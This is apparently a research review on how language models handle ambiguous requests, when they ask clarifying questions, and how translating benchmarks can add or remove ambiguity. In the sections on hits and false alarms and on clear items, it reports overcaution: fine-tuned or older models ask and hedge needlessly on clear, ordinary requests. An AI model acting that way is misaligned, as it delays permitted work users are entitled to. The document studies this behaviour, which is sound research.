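# Ambiguity detection and clarifying questions in multilingual language models, and how to separate them from translation quality

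## Ambiguous requests and the ways a model can reply

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer what people type. Their requests often have more than one reasonable reading. If someone asks for a description of a bat, meaning either the animal or the piece of sports equipment, the model can describe one without comment, describe one and say which it chose, or ask which one the person meant. Ideally, it would handle such requests equally well in every language it serves. This is hard to check because tests in other languages are often translated from English, and a translator can remove an ambiguity, introduce a new one, or garble the request.

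### What makes a request unclear

A request is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable readings that call for different responses. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, apply nearly the same test to questions, requiring that the interpretations lead to different answers. A request is clear if it has only one reasonable reading, or if all its reasonable readings call for the same response. For example, "Suggest a birthday card for my uncle" doesn't specify whether he is a mother's brother or a father's brother, but the request is clear because the same card will do for either.

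Lexical ambiguity occurs when a single word has more than one sense. *Detecting and Translating Language Ambiguity with Multilingual LLMs* (Mehrparvar and Pezzelle, 2024) illustrates it with "Give me the bat!" In Spanish, *llave* can mean a key, a faucet or a wrench. *Lexical ambiguity*, a chapter of an online LibreTexts linguistics textbook, gives a test for whether a word has separate senses or one broad sense. "Pedro bought a *llave*, and so did Juan" cannot naturally mean that Pedro bought a key and Juan a wrench, which shows that these are separate senses. "John is my cousin, and so is Mary" sounds natural because *cousin* has one sense that leaves the person's sex open.

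In structural ambiguity, the meaning of each word is clear, but the words can be grouped in more than one way. Saparina and Lapata's example is "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may limit both genres or only the thrillers. Written as database queries, the two readings differ by a pair of brackets and can return different lists of films. Grammar also permits readings that nobody intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the sentence "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which could in principle mean that the same person has an accident every 10 seconds. This is why the definition includes only *reasonable* readings.

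Referential ambiguity is uncertainty about what a word refers to. *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) gave models short conversations that mentioned a few things and then asked "Why can it fly?" If the conversation mentioned a helicopter and a drum, common sense suggests that "it" means the helicopter. If it also mentioned an owl, "it" could mean either the helicopter or the owl. The question is the same in both conversations, so whether a request is ambiguous depends on what came before it as well as on its wording.

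Many requests leave out something the reply depends on. Philosophers of language would not call these ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "one of my sisters" has a clear meaning and only leaves open which sister. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, call a request underspecified when it does not determine what the user wants, as in "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" They ran an automatic classifier over 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it marked more than 23% as missing a detail without which a good reply is difficult. For a person who gets the wrong answer, it hardly matters whether a word had two senses or a date was missing, so an underspecified request counts here as a kind of ambiguous request. Su and Cardie (2026),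 in *Knowing but Not Showing*, use an equally broad definition. Only one of their six named types of ambiguity, "semantic", is about wording. The others cover things like an unstated year, an unstated country or several people with the same name.

Vagueness differs from ambiguity in that a vague word has a sliding scale of meanings rather than a short list of readings. "Cheap" in "Recommend a cheap bottle of wine" is vague because it has no sharp boundary. LibreTexts observes that most people would call a two-dollar bottle cheap and a five-hundred-dollar bottle expensive, but would hesitate at fifty dollars. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, however, treats lexical vagueness as a form of ambiguity, since one vague expression corresponds to many more precise ones. Testing a model mostly doesn't require settling this dispute. The wine request needs no clarifying question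 because an inexpensive bottle satisfies almost any idea of "cheap". "Delete the old files" is also vague, but it passes the test for an ambiguous request because the cut-off decides which files disappear.

Finally, the model may lack the information needed to answer. "How many people lived in Moose Jaw in 1991?" has one reading and one answer (33,593, according to LibreTexts). A model without this figure should tell the user, because asking what they meant would not help. With an ambiguous request, the user has the missing information. The two cases can still be hard to tell apart from outside. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that many ambiguities in search questions only become apparent when someone looks for the answer. For example, the first Harry Potter film "came out" on one date at its London premiere and on another in cinemas. A model without information about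 the premiere can't identify the second reading, so it can't ask which one the user means.

### Three running examples

"Describe a bat for my child's project" is ambiguous in English. A German speaker cannot leave the matter open in the same way, because the animal is a *Fledermaus* and the thing for hitting a ball is a *Schläger*. Whoever translates the request into German has to choose, and the German request is then clear about the very point that was in doubt. (*Schläger* covers rackets and golf clubs too, so a translator who picks it settles one question and opens a smaller one.)

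"Book me a flight to Paris on Friday" doesn't give a departure city, and an ordinary translation into any language won't either. A model might reasonably infer the city from the user's location or past bookings, but without access to either it cannot book the flight.

The question "When is the next election?" doesn't name a country, but its language is a clue. If it is in Japanese, it is very probably about Japan. In Spanish, it could be about any of about twenty countries. In German, it could be about Germany, Austria or Switzerland, though Germany is most likely because it has the most people. A faithful translation can therefore change the number of reasonable readings, so a model that replies "Which country?" more often in Spanish than in Japanese may be behaving sensibly.

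### The replies available

Suppose a user sends the request about the bat. Leaving aside differences of tone and length, the model can reply in these ways:

| Type of reply | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Silent answer | "Bats are the only mammals capable of powered flight…" |
| Answer with a stated assumption | "I'm assuming you mean the animal. Bats are…" |
| Answer covering each reading | "If it's the animal: … If it's a baseball or cricket bat: …" |
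| Answer plus question | "Bats are flying mammals… Or is the project about sport?" |
| Question alone | "Do you mean the animal or the kind used in baseball?" |
| Refusal | "I can't write this without more information." |

Every reply in the table except the silent answer flags uncertainty, meaning it shows the user there was a problem. Only two of them contain a clarifying question, meaning one whose answer would decide between readings, unlike "Shall I add a picture?"

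Some authors call the silent answer "literal responding", but the name is imprecise. Neither sense of *bat* is more literal than the other, and a model can also adopt a non-literal reading silently. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but a person who passes the salt without comment has treated it as a request. Su and Cardie's question "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" may ask for a translation of the words or for the name of the flower. A model that replies only *cempasúchil*, the Mexican marigold, has chosen the non-literal reading without mentioning the other.

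Which reply is best depends on the request. Herlihy and colleagues weigh a reply's usefulness against the effort it requires from the user, with length as a rough measure of effort, and they distinguish a model that asks up to three questions from one that "interrogates" with more. Saparina and Lapata note that a question adds a round of conversation, while a long answer covering every interpretation is tiring to read and sometimes impossible to write because the interpretations contradict each other. They propose a numbered list of up to five interpretations, each with its answer, and think a question may be better when there are more. A list would suit the bat example well but not the flight, where there are hundreds of possible departure cities and a wrong guess costs money.

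Researchers categorize replies differently, and the differences affect the numbers. Su and Cardie allow labels to overlap, so an answer followed by a question counts as both. Ellinger and Groh assign each reply to only one category, and they instructed their automatic judge to use "clarification" for requests for information that do not list interpretations. A judge that followed this instruction strictly would label some good questions as hedging, such as one that names the two kinds of bat, which is probably the most helpful question available. Yet the example of a clarification in their own paper names two candidates, a helicopter and a gnat.

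### Hits and false alarms

The simplest measure of a model's habits is its asking rate, the share of its replies that contain a clarifying question. An answer plus a question counts, as does a question alone. The rate has to be worked out twice:

- **Hit rate** = ambiguous requests that drew a clarifying question ÷ all ambiguous requests
- **False-alarm rate** = clear requests that drew a clarifying question ÷ all clear requests

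One number is not enough to evaluate when a model asks for clarification. On a test with 100 ambiguous and 100 clear requests, a model that always asks has a hit rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%, since it asks even when someone wants to know the capital of France. A model that never asks scores 0% on both, and one that asks at random half the time scores about 50% on both. These three models differ in how readily they ask, which is their threshold. Sensitivity shows in the gap between the two rates, and all three models have none because they can't tell an ambiguous request from a clear one.

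Su and Cardie put 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions to ten models and reported separately how often each model asked for clarification on the two sets. Without reference passages, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, asked on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, the highest rate of the ten, but also on 5.4% of the clear ones. The larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked on only 2.3% of the ambiguous questions and 0.2% of the clear ones, or about thirteen questions where clarification was wanted and one where it was not. Ranking the models only by how often they asked on ambiguous questions would put Haiku first, although its asking had no visible relation to ambiguity.

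Developers can easily train a model to ask needless questions. Ellinger and Groh fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on pairs of better and worse replies. Its share of correct replies on ambiguous items rose from 13% to 96%, and asking became its most common response. Ellinger and Groh always count a clarification as correct, so a model that asked every time would have scored 100%. The fine-tuned model also asked and hedged more on clear items, where a plain answer was the better reply, in all five languages they tested. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of longer conversations, models asked one type of simulated user too many questions, and asked too few as conversations went on.

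A hit rate well below 100% may be fine. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared models with people in recorded dialogues and found that people rarely asked a clarifying question about a linguistic ambiguity. They mostly carried on, though an unresolved ambiguity sometimes forced a question later. Nobody has a good figure for how often a model should ask, which makes comparing languages attractive, because one might expect the right rate to be similar in English and German.

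### When a model asks less in one language

Suppose a model asks a clarifying question in response to 40% of the ambiguous requests in an English test and 22% of the same requests in German. This difference may mean that the model is worse at handling ambiguity in German.

The gap may also come from the German items. Suppose translation removed the ambiguity from half of them, as it did with the bat. A model with a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 4% in both languages would then ask a clarifying question on 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4% = 22% of the German items, which would explain the whole gap without any difference in the model. The scoring could also produce a gap. Formal Japanese questions often end in the particle *ka* and a full stop, so a program that searches for question marks will miss them, and an automatic judge that agrees with people about English replies may agree with them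 less about Arabic ones.

Ellinger and Groh's study, one of the few to compare reply types across languages, does not rule out any of the three explanations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave replies that counted as correct on 81% of the ambiguous English items, 51% of the French and 47% of the Arabic. Ellinger and Groh attribute such differences to the languages each model is strongest in. But they translated the conversations from English with DeepL, a machine-translation service, and some of the test questions changed meaning in translation. "Why is it hot?" was supposed to be about one of the objects in the conversation. The French version, "Pourquoi fait-il chaud ?", means "Why is the weather hot?", and the Arabic version explicitly mentions the weather. A model that sensibly answered about the weather would name none of the objects, and the scoring rule would mark it wrong. Similarly,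 "Why can it run fast?" became, in French, a question about why something can *function* quickly.

These two questions out of eight are unlikely to explain a thirty-point gap by themselves, but the published totals pool all eight, so their contribution is unknown. The judge's accuracy outside English is also unknown. One of the researchers labelled 500 English replies by hand and found that the judge agreed with 98% of the labels, but they did no such check in the other four languages. They acknowledge both limitations. GPT-4o may well have been worse at resolving ambiguity in French, but that weakness could account for most of the thirty points or only a few of them.

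## How benchmarks decide that a request is ambiguous

Someone has to decide which requests are ambiguous before anyone can work out a hit rate. Researchers who build benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with agreed correct responses) have mostly done this in one of three ways. They look for questions that turn out to have several answers, write requests to fit a list of ambiguity types, or remove a detail from a clear request. Each method lets in some items that most people wouldn't call ambiguous.

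### Questions with several answers

Min and colleagues built AmbigQA from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. A question counted as clear if they found a single answer and ambiguous if they found more. For each answer to an ambiguous question, they wrote a minimally edited version of the question, called a "disambiguated rewrite" in the dataset.

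One example is the question "What season does meredith and derek get married in grey's anatomy?", which is about two characters in an American hospital drama. The annotators found that the couple marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7, so they wrote one version of the question containing "informally" and another containing "legally". The two answers show that the original question is ambiguous, and the words that differ between the two versions show what a clarifying question would have to ask about.

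This method uses real questions and needs no theory of ambiguity, but it depends on how thoroughly the annotators search, because a "clear" label in AmbigQA means only that nobody found a second answer. For the development questions, two annotators searched separately, and a third reviewed their answers unless they matched exactly. Of these questions, 51% had more than one answer. For the training questions, one annotator searched and nobody reviewed the result. Only 47% of those had more than one answer, and Min and colleagues think the lone annotators missed some. Even the paired annotators often disagreed. Their answer lists scored 60.8 against each other on F1, a measure of overlap on which identical lists score 100.

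Questions about the present are hard to classify. "When does the new family guy season come out?" has one answer on any given day. But the instructions required annotators to rewrite such questions for up to three recent events before January 2018, so this one has three answers, for seasons 14, 15 and 16, and counts as ambiguous. A model that knows today's date would not need to ask for clarification. "Who was british pm and viceroy during quit india movement?" also has two answers, but only because it combines two questions.

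In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) found more such items while assembling AmbigQA-HQ, a cleaner set of 100 questions, 96 of them from AmbigQA. They rejected "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" because the annotators had reached a second answer only by changing the question to ask about the first *woman*. In many of the items they kept, they added readings the annotators had missed and corrected wrong answers.

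### Requests written to fit a list of types

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, started with eight categories of ambiguity and filled them from existing datasets, with the language model GPT-4 writing many of the requests. Their counts add up to 12,134 items, of which 5,782 are ambiguous and 6,352 clear. What makes an item ambiguous differs from category to category:

| Category | Example | Why the item counts as ambiguous |
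|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast." | It names something that doesn't exist |
| Contradiction | A sorting task with the rule left out | The worked examples fit two different rules |
| Lexical | "Tell me about the source of Nile." | It contains a name or word with several listed senses |
| Semantic | "When did he land on the moon?" | A pronoun could refer to more than one person |
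| Who, when, where, what | "Tell me how to reach New York." | AmbigQA gives several answers, or GPT-4 called it ambiguous and a person agreed |

For the lexical category, GPT-4 received a word or name with its senses and wrote an ambiguous request using it, then a clarifying question, then a clear version of the request. One item uses "moped", which is both the past tense of "mope" and a small motorbike. The request is "What are some common symptoms of someone who is moped?", and the reference clarifying question asks whether the user means a gloomy person or a motorbike. But "someone who is" rules out the motorbike, so the request has only one reasonable reading. The example about the Nile has a similar weakness, since the other reading is a board game that few people have heard of.

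Other categories have different problems. The "unfamiliar" items include "What is the latitude of the habitat of inyidiidae?", which asks about an animal group invented for an earlier dataset. Like the question about Moose Jaw, this question has only one reading, so it tests whether a model admits a gap in its knowledge.

"Suggest me some gifts for my mother" is harder to judge. The best gift depends on the mother, but a varied list of ten would satisfy most people who typed the request. Whether it's ambiguous depends on how good a reply has to be, and reasonable people could label it either way. "Give me the steps to purchase a new pair of shoes" seems easier. The reference clarifying question is whether the user wants to buy online or in a shop, but a short reply could cover both.

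Zhang and colleagues had four language experts review each item and a fifth settle differences, and they discarded items on which the experts still disagreed after discussion. Two of the researchers then examined 400 of the finished items and judged 92.4% of the labels correct, which leaves about 30 wrong. Discarding disputed items makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes borderline requests like the one about gifts, and such requests are common in real use.

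### Requests with a detail removed

A researcher can create ambiguity by deleting something the model needs, instead of searching for it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a booking system. In its automated process, GPT-5.4 writes a clear task and the sequence of tool calls that completes it. It then writes a second version with one change to the request, the data or the tools, so that the agent should not act. Finally, a program runs the clear task's calls in a simulated environment to confirm that they work. The process produced 263 pairs, each with a "should-act" and a "should-abstain" version.

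The pairs cover eight reasons for holding back, such as a broken tool, but only two involve ambiguity. In the "missing parameter" pairs, the request lacks a necessary detail, as in "Send the patient's record to varun@gmail.com". The matching clear request would name the patient, and a check confirms that the instruction doesn't specify whose record to send without the name. In the "ambiguous action" pairs, the instruction has several meanings. "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe, and the check confirms that the environment offers at least two actions the user might have meant. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another company, reviews the items for counterexamples. Three human annotators each judged the same 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed.

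Deleting a detail from a request doesn't always make it ambiguous. If the simulated clinic has only one patient, an agent can find the right record without being given a name. The detail has to be missing from everything the model can see, including the data its tools return. The original request can also be ambiguous, even when it is complete. If the clinic has two patients called Maria Lopez, "Send Maria Lopez's record" needs a clarifying question. Running the tool calls shows that a task can be done in one way, but a user might have meant another.

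### Clear items and pairs

A benchmark needs clear items as well as ambiguous ones to detect a model that asks about everything. Zhang and colleagues told Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, either to answer each request or to ask a clarifying question, and it asked almost every time. It was right about 50% of the time in categories with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear items, and about 21% of the time in categories with four clear items for every ambiguous one. A model that always asked would score 50% and 20%. On the ambiguous items alone, Llama 2 would have looked nearly perfect. The result is too old to describe current models, but any model could be misjudged in the same way.

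Clear items that come from somewhere else leave a subtler problem. If the ambiguous requests in a benchmark tend to be shorter, or more often about films, a model can learn to tell the two groups apart without understanding either. The last four categories in CLAMBER all share one pool of 3,884 clear requests, which nobody wrote to match particular ambiguous ones. In a pair, the topic and most of the wording stay the same. (Even then, if the ambiguous half is always the shorter one, its length is still a clue.)

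Liu and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the agent gets both halves right. An agent that always acts scores 0% because it fails the should-abstain half of every pair, and one that always refuses scores 0% because it fails the other half. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 25%. Of the 17 models they tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was almost level at 59.4%.

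Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the should-act tasks but only 65.4% of the should-abstain tasks, while Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%. The two models have different thresholds for acting. The paired score does not show this difference, so it needs to be reported alongside the separate rates. Pairing the tasks also revealed a pattern that separate sets of items could not, which is that a model that passed the should-act half of a given pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to pass the should-abstain half.

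On the pairs that concern ambiguity, the best scores were 69.4% for missing parameters (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 53.3% for ambiguous actions (GLM-5, a Chinese open model). Each category has fewer than 40 pairs and each model ran them once, so differences of a few points mean little. The scores don't measure how often a model asks for clarification, because Liu and colleagues accept an explicit refusal as well as a clarifying question. An agent that replied "I can't send that record" would pass without finding out which patient the user meant.

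### Whether ambiguity depends on the model

Except for CLAMBER's "unfamiliar" items, these labels describe a request without regard to what the tested model knows. Tang and colleagues argue that the model's knowledge matters too. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. One model may know both answers, while another may know only one.

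They write *W*(*x*) for the set of all correct answers that a question *x* allows, under any of its readings. The number of answers in this set is the question's "world ambiguity". For a particular model, they define a smaller set:

*M*(*x*) = the answers *y* in *W*(*x*) for which *p*(*y* | *x*) > 0

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*. In practice, this probability has to be more than negligible for an answer to count, because a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability. The question is ambiguous for that model if *M*(*x*) contains at least two answers.

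A "clarification" in their paper is a more specific version of the question, like the rewrites in AmbigQA, rather than a question to the user. It must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. Two clarifications with the same answer count as the same. If every correct answer has at least one clarification, it follows that answers and groups of clarifications match one to one, so it should be possible to go from an answer to a clarification and back again. Their method for estimating *M*(*x*), CircleClar, checks whether the model can make this round trip:

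1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer, and merge the lists.
2. For each answer, have the model write a more specific question that leads to it.
3. Put that question to the model ten times. Keep the answer if it is the most frequent reply and comes back at least six times.
4. Count the answers that remain. With none the model should decline, with one it should answer, and with two or more it should ask the user.

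If a model listed a third actor who was in neither film, it would probably fail to write a question that reliably led back to that name, and the third step would remove the actor from the list.

To test the method, Tang and colleagues needed to know which readings each model could answer. They gave each model the human-written rewrites and kept the correct answers it produced at least nine times out of ten. Larger models could answer more of the readings, but even the largest fell well short of answering them all.

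CircleClar recovered these sets best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. On AmbigQA-HQ with GPT-5.4-mini, its F1 score was 74.1, against 63.9 for the next best method. With the larger GPT-5.5, however, ICE, an adapted older method, scored 77.9 and CircleClar 68.9. CircleClar was also the best overall at detecting which questions were ambiguous for a given model, a task on which most other methods did little better than guessing. These comparisons may somewhat overstate CircleClar's advantage, because the reference sets and the method both accept an answer when the model keeps returning to it.

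With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar scored lower on the ordinary AmbigQA questions (46.6) than on 100 hand-picked ones. Tang and colleagues think faulty annotations explain most of the drop, though the hand-picked questions may also be easier.

The model-dependent view is partly right. A model that names one actor without comment may have information about both films but fail to mention the ambiguity, or it may have no information about the 2016 film. Training it to ask more questions won't supply that missing information. If a benchmark marks both failures wrong in the same way, developers can't tell which problem to fix.

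But the user doesn't know which answers are available to the model. Someone who meant the 2016 film gets the wrong answer from either model, and under the rule in step 4, the model with one available answer should give it. The rule also overlooks a model that can identify both films but has the cast of only one. That model could answer "In the 1967 film it was Sterling Holloway", which would alert the user to the ambiguity. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that *M*(*x*) leaves out readings that a model can identify but can't answer. Many requests don't depend on factual knowledge at all. A model can detect that a request for a flight to Paris lacks a departure city without any information about Lyon or Madrid.

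The view that ambiguity belongs to a request and its human readers also has a problem, because readers differ. For example, an annotator who checks Wikipedia finds two release dates for the Harry Potter film, while a casual reader would expect one.

For comparing languages, it still seems better to let human readers decide which requests are ambiguous, and to test separately whether the model knows the facts behind each reading. Suppose a model can name both actors when someone asks in English but only Holloway when someone asks in Swahili. Under the model-dependent definition, the question is ambiguous for the model in English and clear in Swahili. The model would then be correct to ask a clarifying question in English and to answer without one in Swahili. A comparison based on those labels would show no problem, even though Swahili speakers got worse help.

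### Carrying the labels into another language

The cheapest way to make a benchmark in another language is to translate the requests and copy the labels. How safe this is depends on what the label rests on:

| What the label rests on | Is translation alone enough? |
|---|---|
| A missing detail, such as a patient's name | Usually |
| A template that lists both readings | Usually |
| An invented name | Usually, though it tests knowledge more than ambiguity |
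| Several answers found in English Wikipedia | No, someone should search again |
| A pronoun | No, a native speaker should judge it |
| A word with several senses | No, and the ambiguity will often disappear |
| Being a clear request | No, a native speaker should judge it |

Requests that are ambiguous because a detail is missing are the safest to translate, provided that the language doesn't suggest the detail, as Japanese suggests Japan when someone asks about "the next election". Requests built from templates are also fairly safe. In one of CLAMBER's sorting tasks, "The critic is in the restaurant" is labelled X, "The butterfly is in the river" is labelled Y, and the model has to label "The boar is in the theatre". The rule could be about humans or about indoor places. In Spanish, it could also be about grammatical gender, because *crítico* and *jabalí* (boar) are masculine and *mariposa*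 (butterfly) is feminine. The template that Zhang and colleagues used rules out this third reading by naming the two possible rules.

A list of answers taken from an encyclopedia can be incomplete for a translated question, even though the facts are the same everywhere. German cinemas showed both *Jungle Book* films dubbed, so a German who asks who voiced the snake may well mean the German actor. The translated question then has up to four reasonable answers, but the copied label lists two. To complete it, someone would have to repeat the search with German users in mind.

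Translation can make a clear request ambiguous, which is easy to overlook. "Anna met Peter after she won the lottery. Who won?" is clear in English, but Finnish uses *hän* for both "he" and "she", so in a straightforward Finnish translation the winner could be either of them. A model that asked which one would be behaving sensibly, but its question would count as a false alarm under a label copied from the English. Liu and colleagues leave a multilingual version of their benchmark to future work, and they would face this problem with both halves of every pair.

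## Recognising ambiguity and deciding to ask

A model that answers an ambiguous request without mentioning the ambiguity may have missed it, or may have detected it and answered anyway. The remedies differ, so researchers test recognition and behaviour separately. They test recognition by asking the model whether a request is ambiguous, and behaviour by sending the request itself and checking whether the reply contains a clarifying question.

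### The same questions, judged and answered

Su and Cardie ran both tests on their 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA. In the judging test, they gave each of the ten models a definition of ambiguity and asked for a verdict, an explanation and a list of readings. In the answering test, they sent the models the question and used another model, GPT-5 nano, to classify each reply as an answer, a refusal or a request for clarification. They ran each test with and without the Wikipedia passages that come with the question.

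Without passages, eight of the ten models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but the same eight called between 41% and 68% of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o called 65% of AmbigQA's disambiguated rewrites ambiguous. When models labelled an ambiguous question correctly, their reasons often differed from people's. They were more likely than people to cite a shared name and less likely to cite an unstated scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?"

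In the answering test, no model asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous questions, and seven of the ten asked on fewer than 1%. GPT-4.1 labelled 75.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly but asked about only two of the 575 (0.3%). Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

Adding passages made clarifying questions even rarer. The share of ambiguous questions on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie think models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. For Haiku, though, the change was mostly an improvement. It lost half of its useful clarifying questions, but it also stopped asking about 21 of the 23 clear questions it had queried before, which cut its rate on clear questions from 5.4% to 0.5%.

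"Not showing" is also a stronger description than the test supports. The judge had no category for replies that stated an assumption or listed several readings. A reply to "Who played Annie?" that named the actress in each film version would have counted as a plain answer, even though it shows the user that the question is ambiguous. The results establish that these models rarely asked, but not how often they answered without indicating the ambiguity.

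None of the models was newer than 2025. (The paper's text names Claude 3.5 models, but an appendix table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.) *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated user. It drew on AmbigQA and other sources, and gave the models no hint that the requests were ambiguous. These models also tried to answer in the first turn, and they often assumed the wrong reading.

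### Sensitivity and threshold

GPT-4.1's 75.5% hit rate in the judging test may only reflect a low threshold, so the gap between that figure and its 0.3% is not enough to show that almost all of the model's knowledge goes unused. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures sensitivity and threshold separately.

The theory assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence for ambiguity. Ambiguous requests produce more on average, but the two groups overlap, and each forms a bell curve of the same width. The model says "ambiguous", or asks a question, when the evidence passes a threshold. Two formulas recover the picture from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

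*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and is 0 when a model can't distinguish the groups. The threshold, *c*, is 0 when it lies halfway between the centres. It is negative for a model biased towards "yes" and positive for one biased towards "no". With a *d′* of 1 and a *c* of 0, a model has 69% hits and 31% false alarms.

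Suppose a model gives these results:

| Task | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | 75% | 50% | 0.674 − 0 = 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Asking | 5% | 1% | −1.645 − (−2.326) = 0.68 | 1.99 |

The hit rate falls from 75% for the model's judgments to 5% for its questions, but sensitivity is practically the same, which means that its questions distinguish ambiguous from clear requests about as well as its judgments do. The model's threshold for asking is much higher. "Knowing but not showing" describes this case fairly well if "knowing" is meant in a modest sense, since a *d′* of 0.67 is weak.

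This weakness limits what a developer could gain by lowering the threshold. If the model asked about 30% of ambiguous requests with the same sensitivity, it would also ask about roughly 12% of clear ones. Herlihy and colleagues' classifier marked about 23% of real requests as missing an important detail. Among 1,000 requests with that mix, the model would ask 69 useful questions and 89 unnecessary ones. To improve on this, it would have to recognise ambiguity more accurately as well as be more willing to ask.

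The same formulas can be applied to Su and Cardie's published rates without passages:

| Model | Judging: hits / false alarms | Judging: *d′* | Judging: *c* | Asking: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% / 51.8% | 0.65 | −0.37 | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% / 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.58 | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% / 5.9% | 0.53 | 1.30 | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% / 30.4% | 0.63 | 0.20 | 2.3% / 0.2% |
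| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% / 61.6% | 0.19 | −0.39 | 4.9% / 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% / 68.2% | 0.04 | −0.49 | 1.9% / 2.8% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about equally good at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, although their hit rates (the share of ambiguous questions they labelled correctly) were 15% and 80%. Qwen2.5-14B had a hit rate of 70% but almost no ability to distinguish the two kinds of question.

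Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes closest to the invented case. Its *d′* for asking is about 0.8 and its *c* is about 2.4, so its sensitivity was at least as good when asking as when judging. But it asked about only one clear question. If it had asked about three, its *d′* would have been about 0.45. For the GPT models in the table, *d′* for asking can't be calculated because *z*(0%) is minus infinity. A benchmark needs many more items, or a model that asks more often, to measure sensitivity in this range.

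The formulas also change the apparent effect of the passages. Su and Cardie conclude that this context did little to help models recognise ambiguity and mostly pushed them towards calling questions clear. But in nine of the ten models, the gain on one group of questions exceeded any loss on the other, and *d′* rose. GPT-4o's hit rate fell from 80.3% to 62.4%, but its false-alarm rate fell from 61.9% to 35.8%, so its *d′* rose from 0.55 to 0.68. The passages raised its threshold for calling a question ambiguous and made it somewhat better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

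These measures are useful for comparing languages because a model might recognise ambiguity equally well in two languages but ask less readily in one. They do not correct for wrong labels. In the earlier example, where translation removed the ambiguity from half of the German items, the model's *d′* would fall from 1.50 in English to 0.98 in German, which looks like poorer recognition even though the model is equally good in both languages.

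### When a question is worth its cost

Even a model with perfect recognition shouldn't ask about every ambiguous request. Suppose the likeliest reading has probability *p*. If the model answers on that reading, it is right with probability *p*, and otherwise it costs the user some amount *L*. The expected cost of answering is therefore (1 − *p*)*L*. A question costs the user *k*, whichever reading they meant. The model should ask when

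(1 − *p*)*L* > *k*

which is the same as *p* < 1 − *k*/*L*.

Suppose a user who has made nine of their last ten bookings from Manchester writes "Book me a flight to Paris on Friday", so that *p*, the probability that they want to leave from Manchester, is about 0.9. If changing a wrong ticket costs £80 and answering a question takes 20 pence worth of the user's time, guessing has an expected cost of £8, so the model should ask unless it is more than 99.75% sure of Manchester. Now suppose a user wants a description of a bat for a school project, and the model is also 90% sure that they mean the animal. A wrong description wastes perhaps 50 pence worth of time, so guessing has an expected cost of 5 pence, and the model should answer without asking unless its confidence is below 60%.

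The rule assumes that the user will answer, that one answer settles the matter and that all wrong guesses are equally harmful. It also assumes that the model has a good estimate of *p* and can respond correctly once the reading is clear. If the model responds correctly to a clear reading only with probability *r*, whichever reading the user meant, and every failure causes the same loss *L*, the condition becomes *r*(1 − *p*)*L* > *k*. Asking which *Jungle Book* film someone means is less useful if the model probably can't name the actor in either.

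The model can also answer and state its assumption, as in "I'm assuming you mean the animal." This takes almost no time to read and lets the user correct a wrong guess with one short message, so it is often better than asking or answering silently. It helps much less if an agent states its assumption after acting on it, for example by buying a ticket.

By this rule, the models in Su and Cardie's results may sometimes be right not to ask, since a wrong answer to a trivia question usually does little harm. But asking only 0.3% of the time would be right only if nearly every question had one dominant reading or errors did almost no harm.

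### Methods for deciding when to ask

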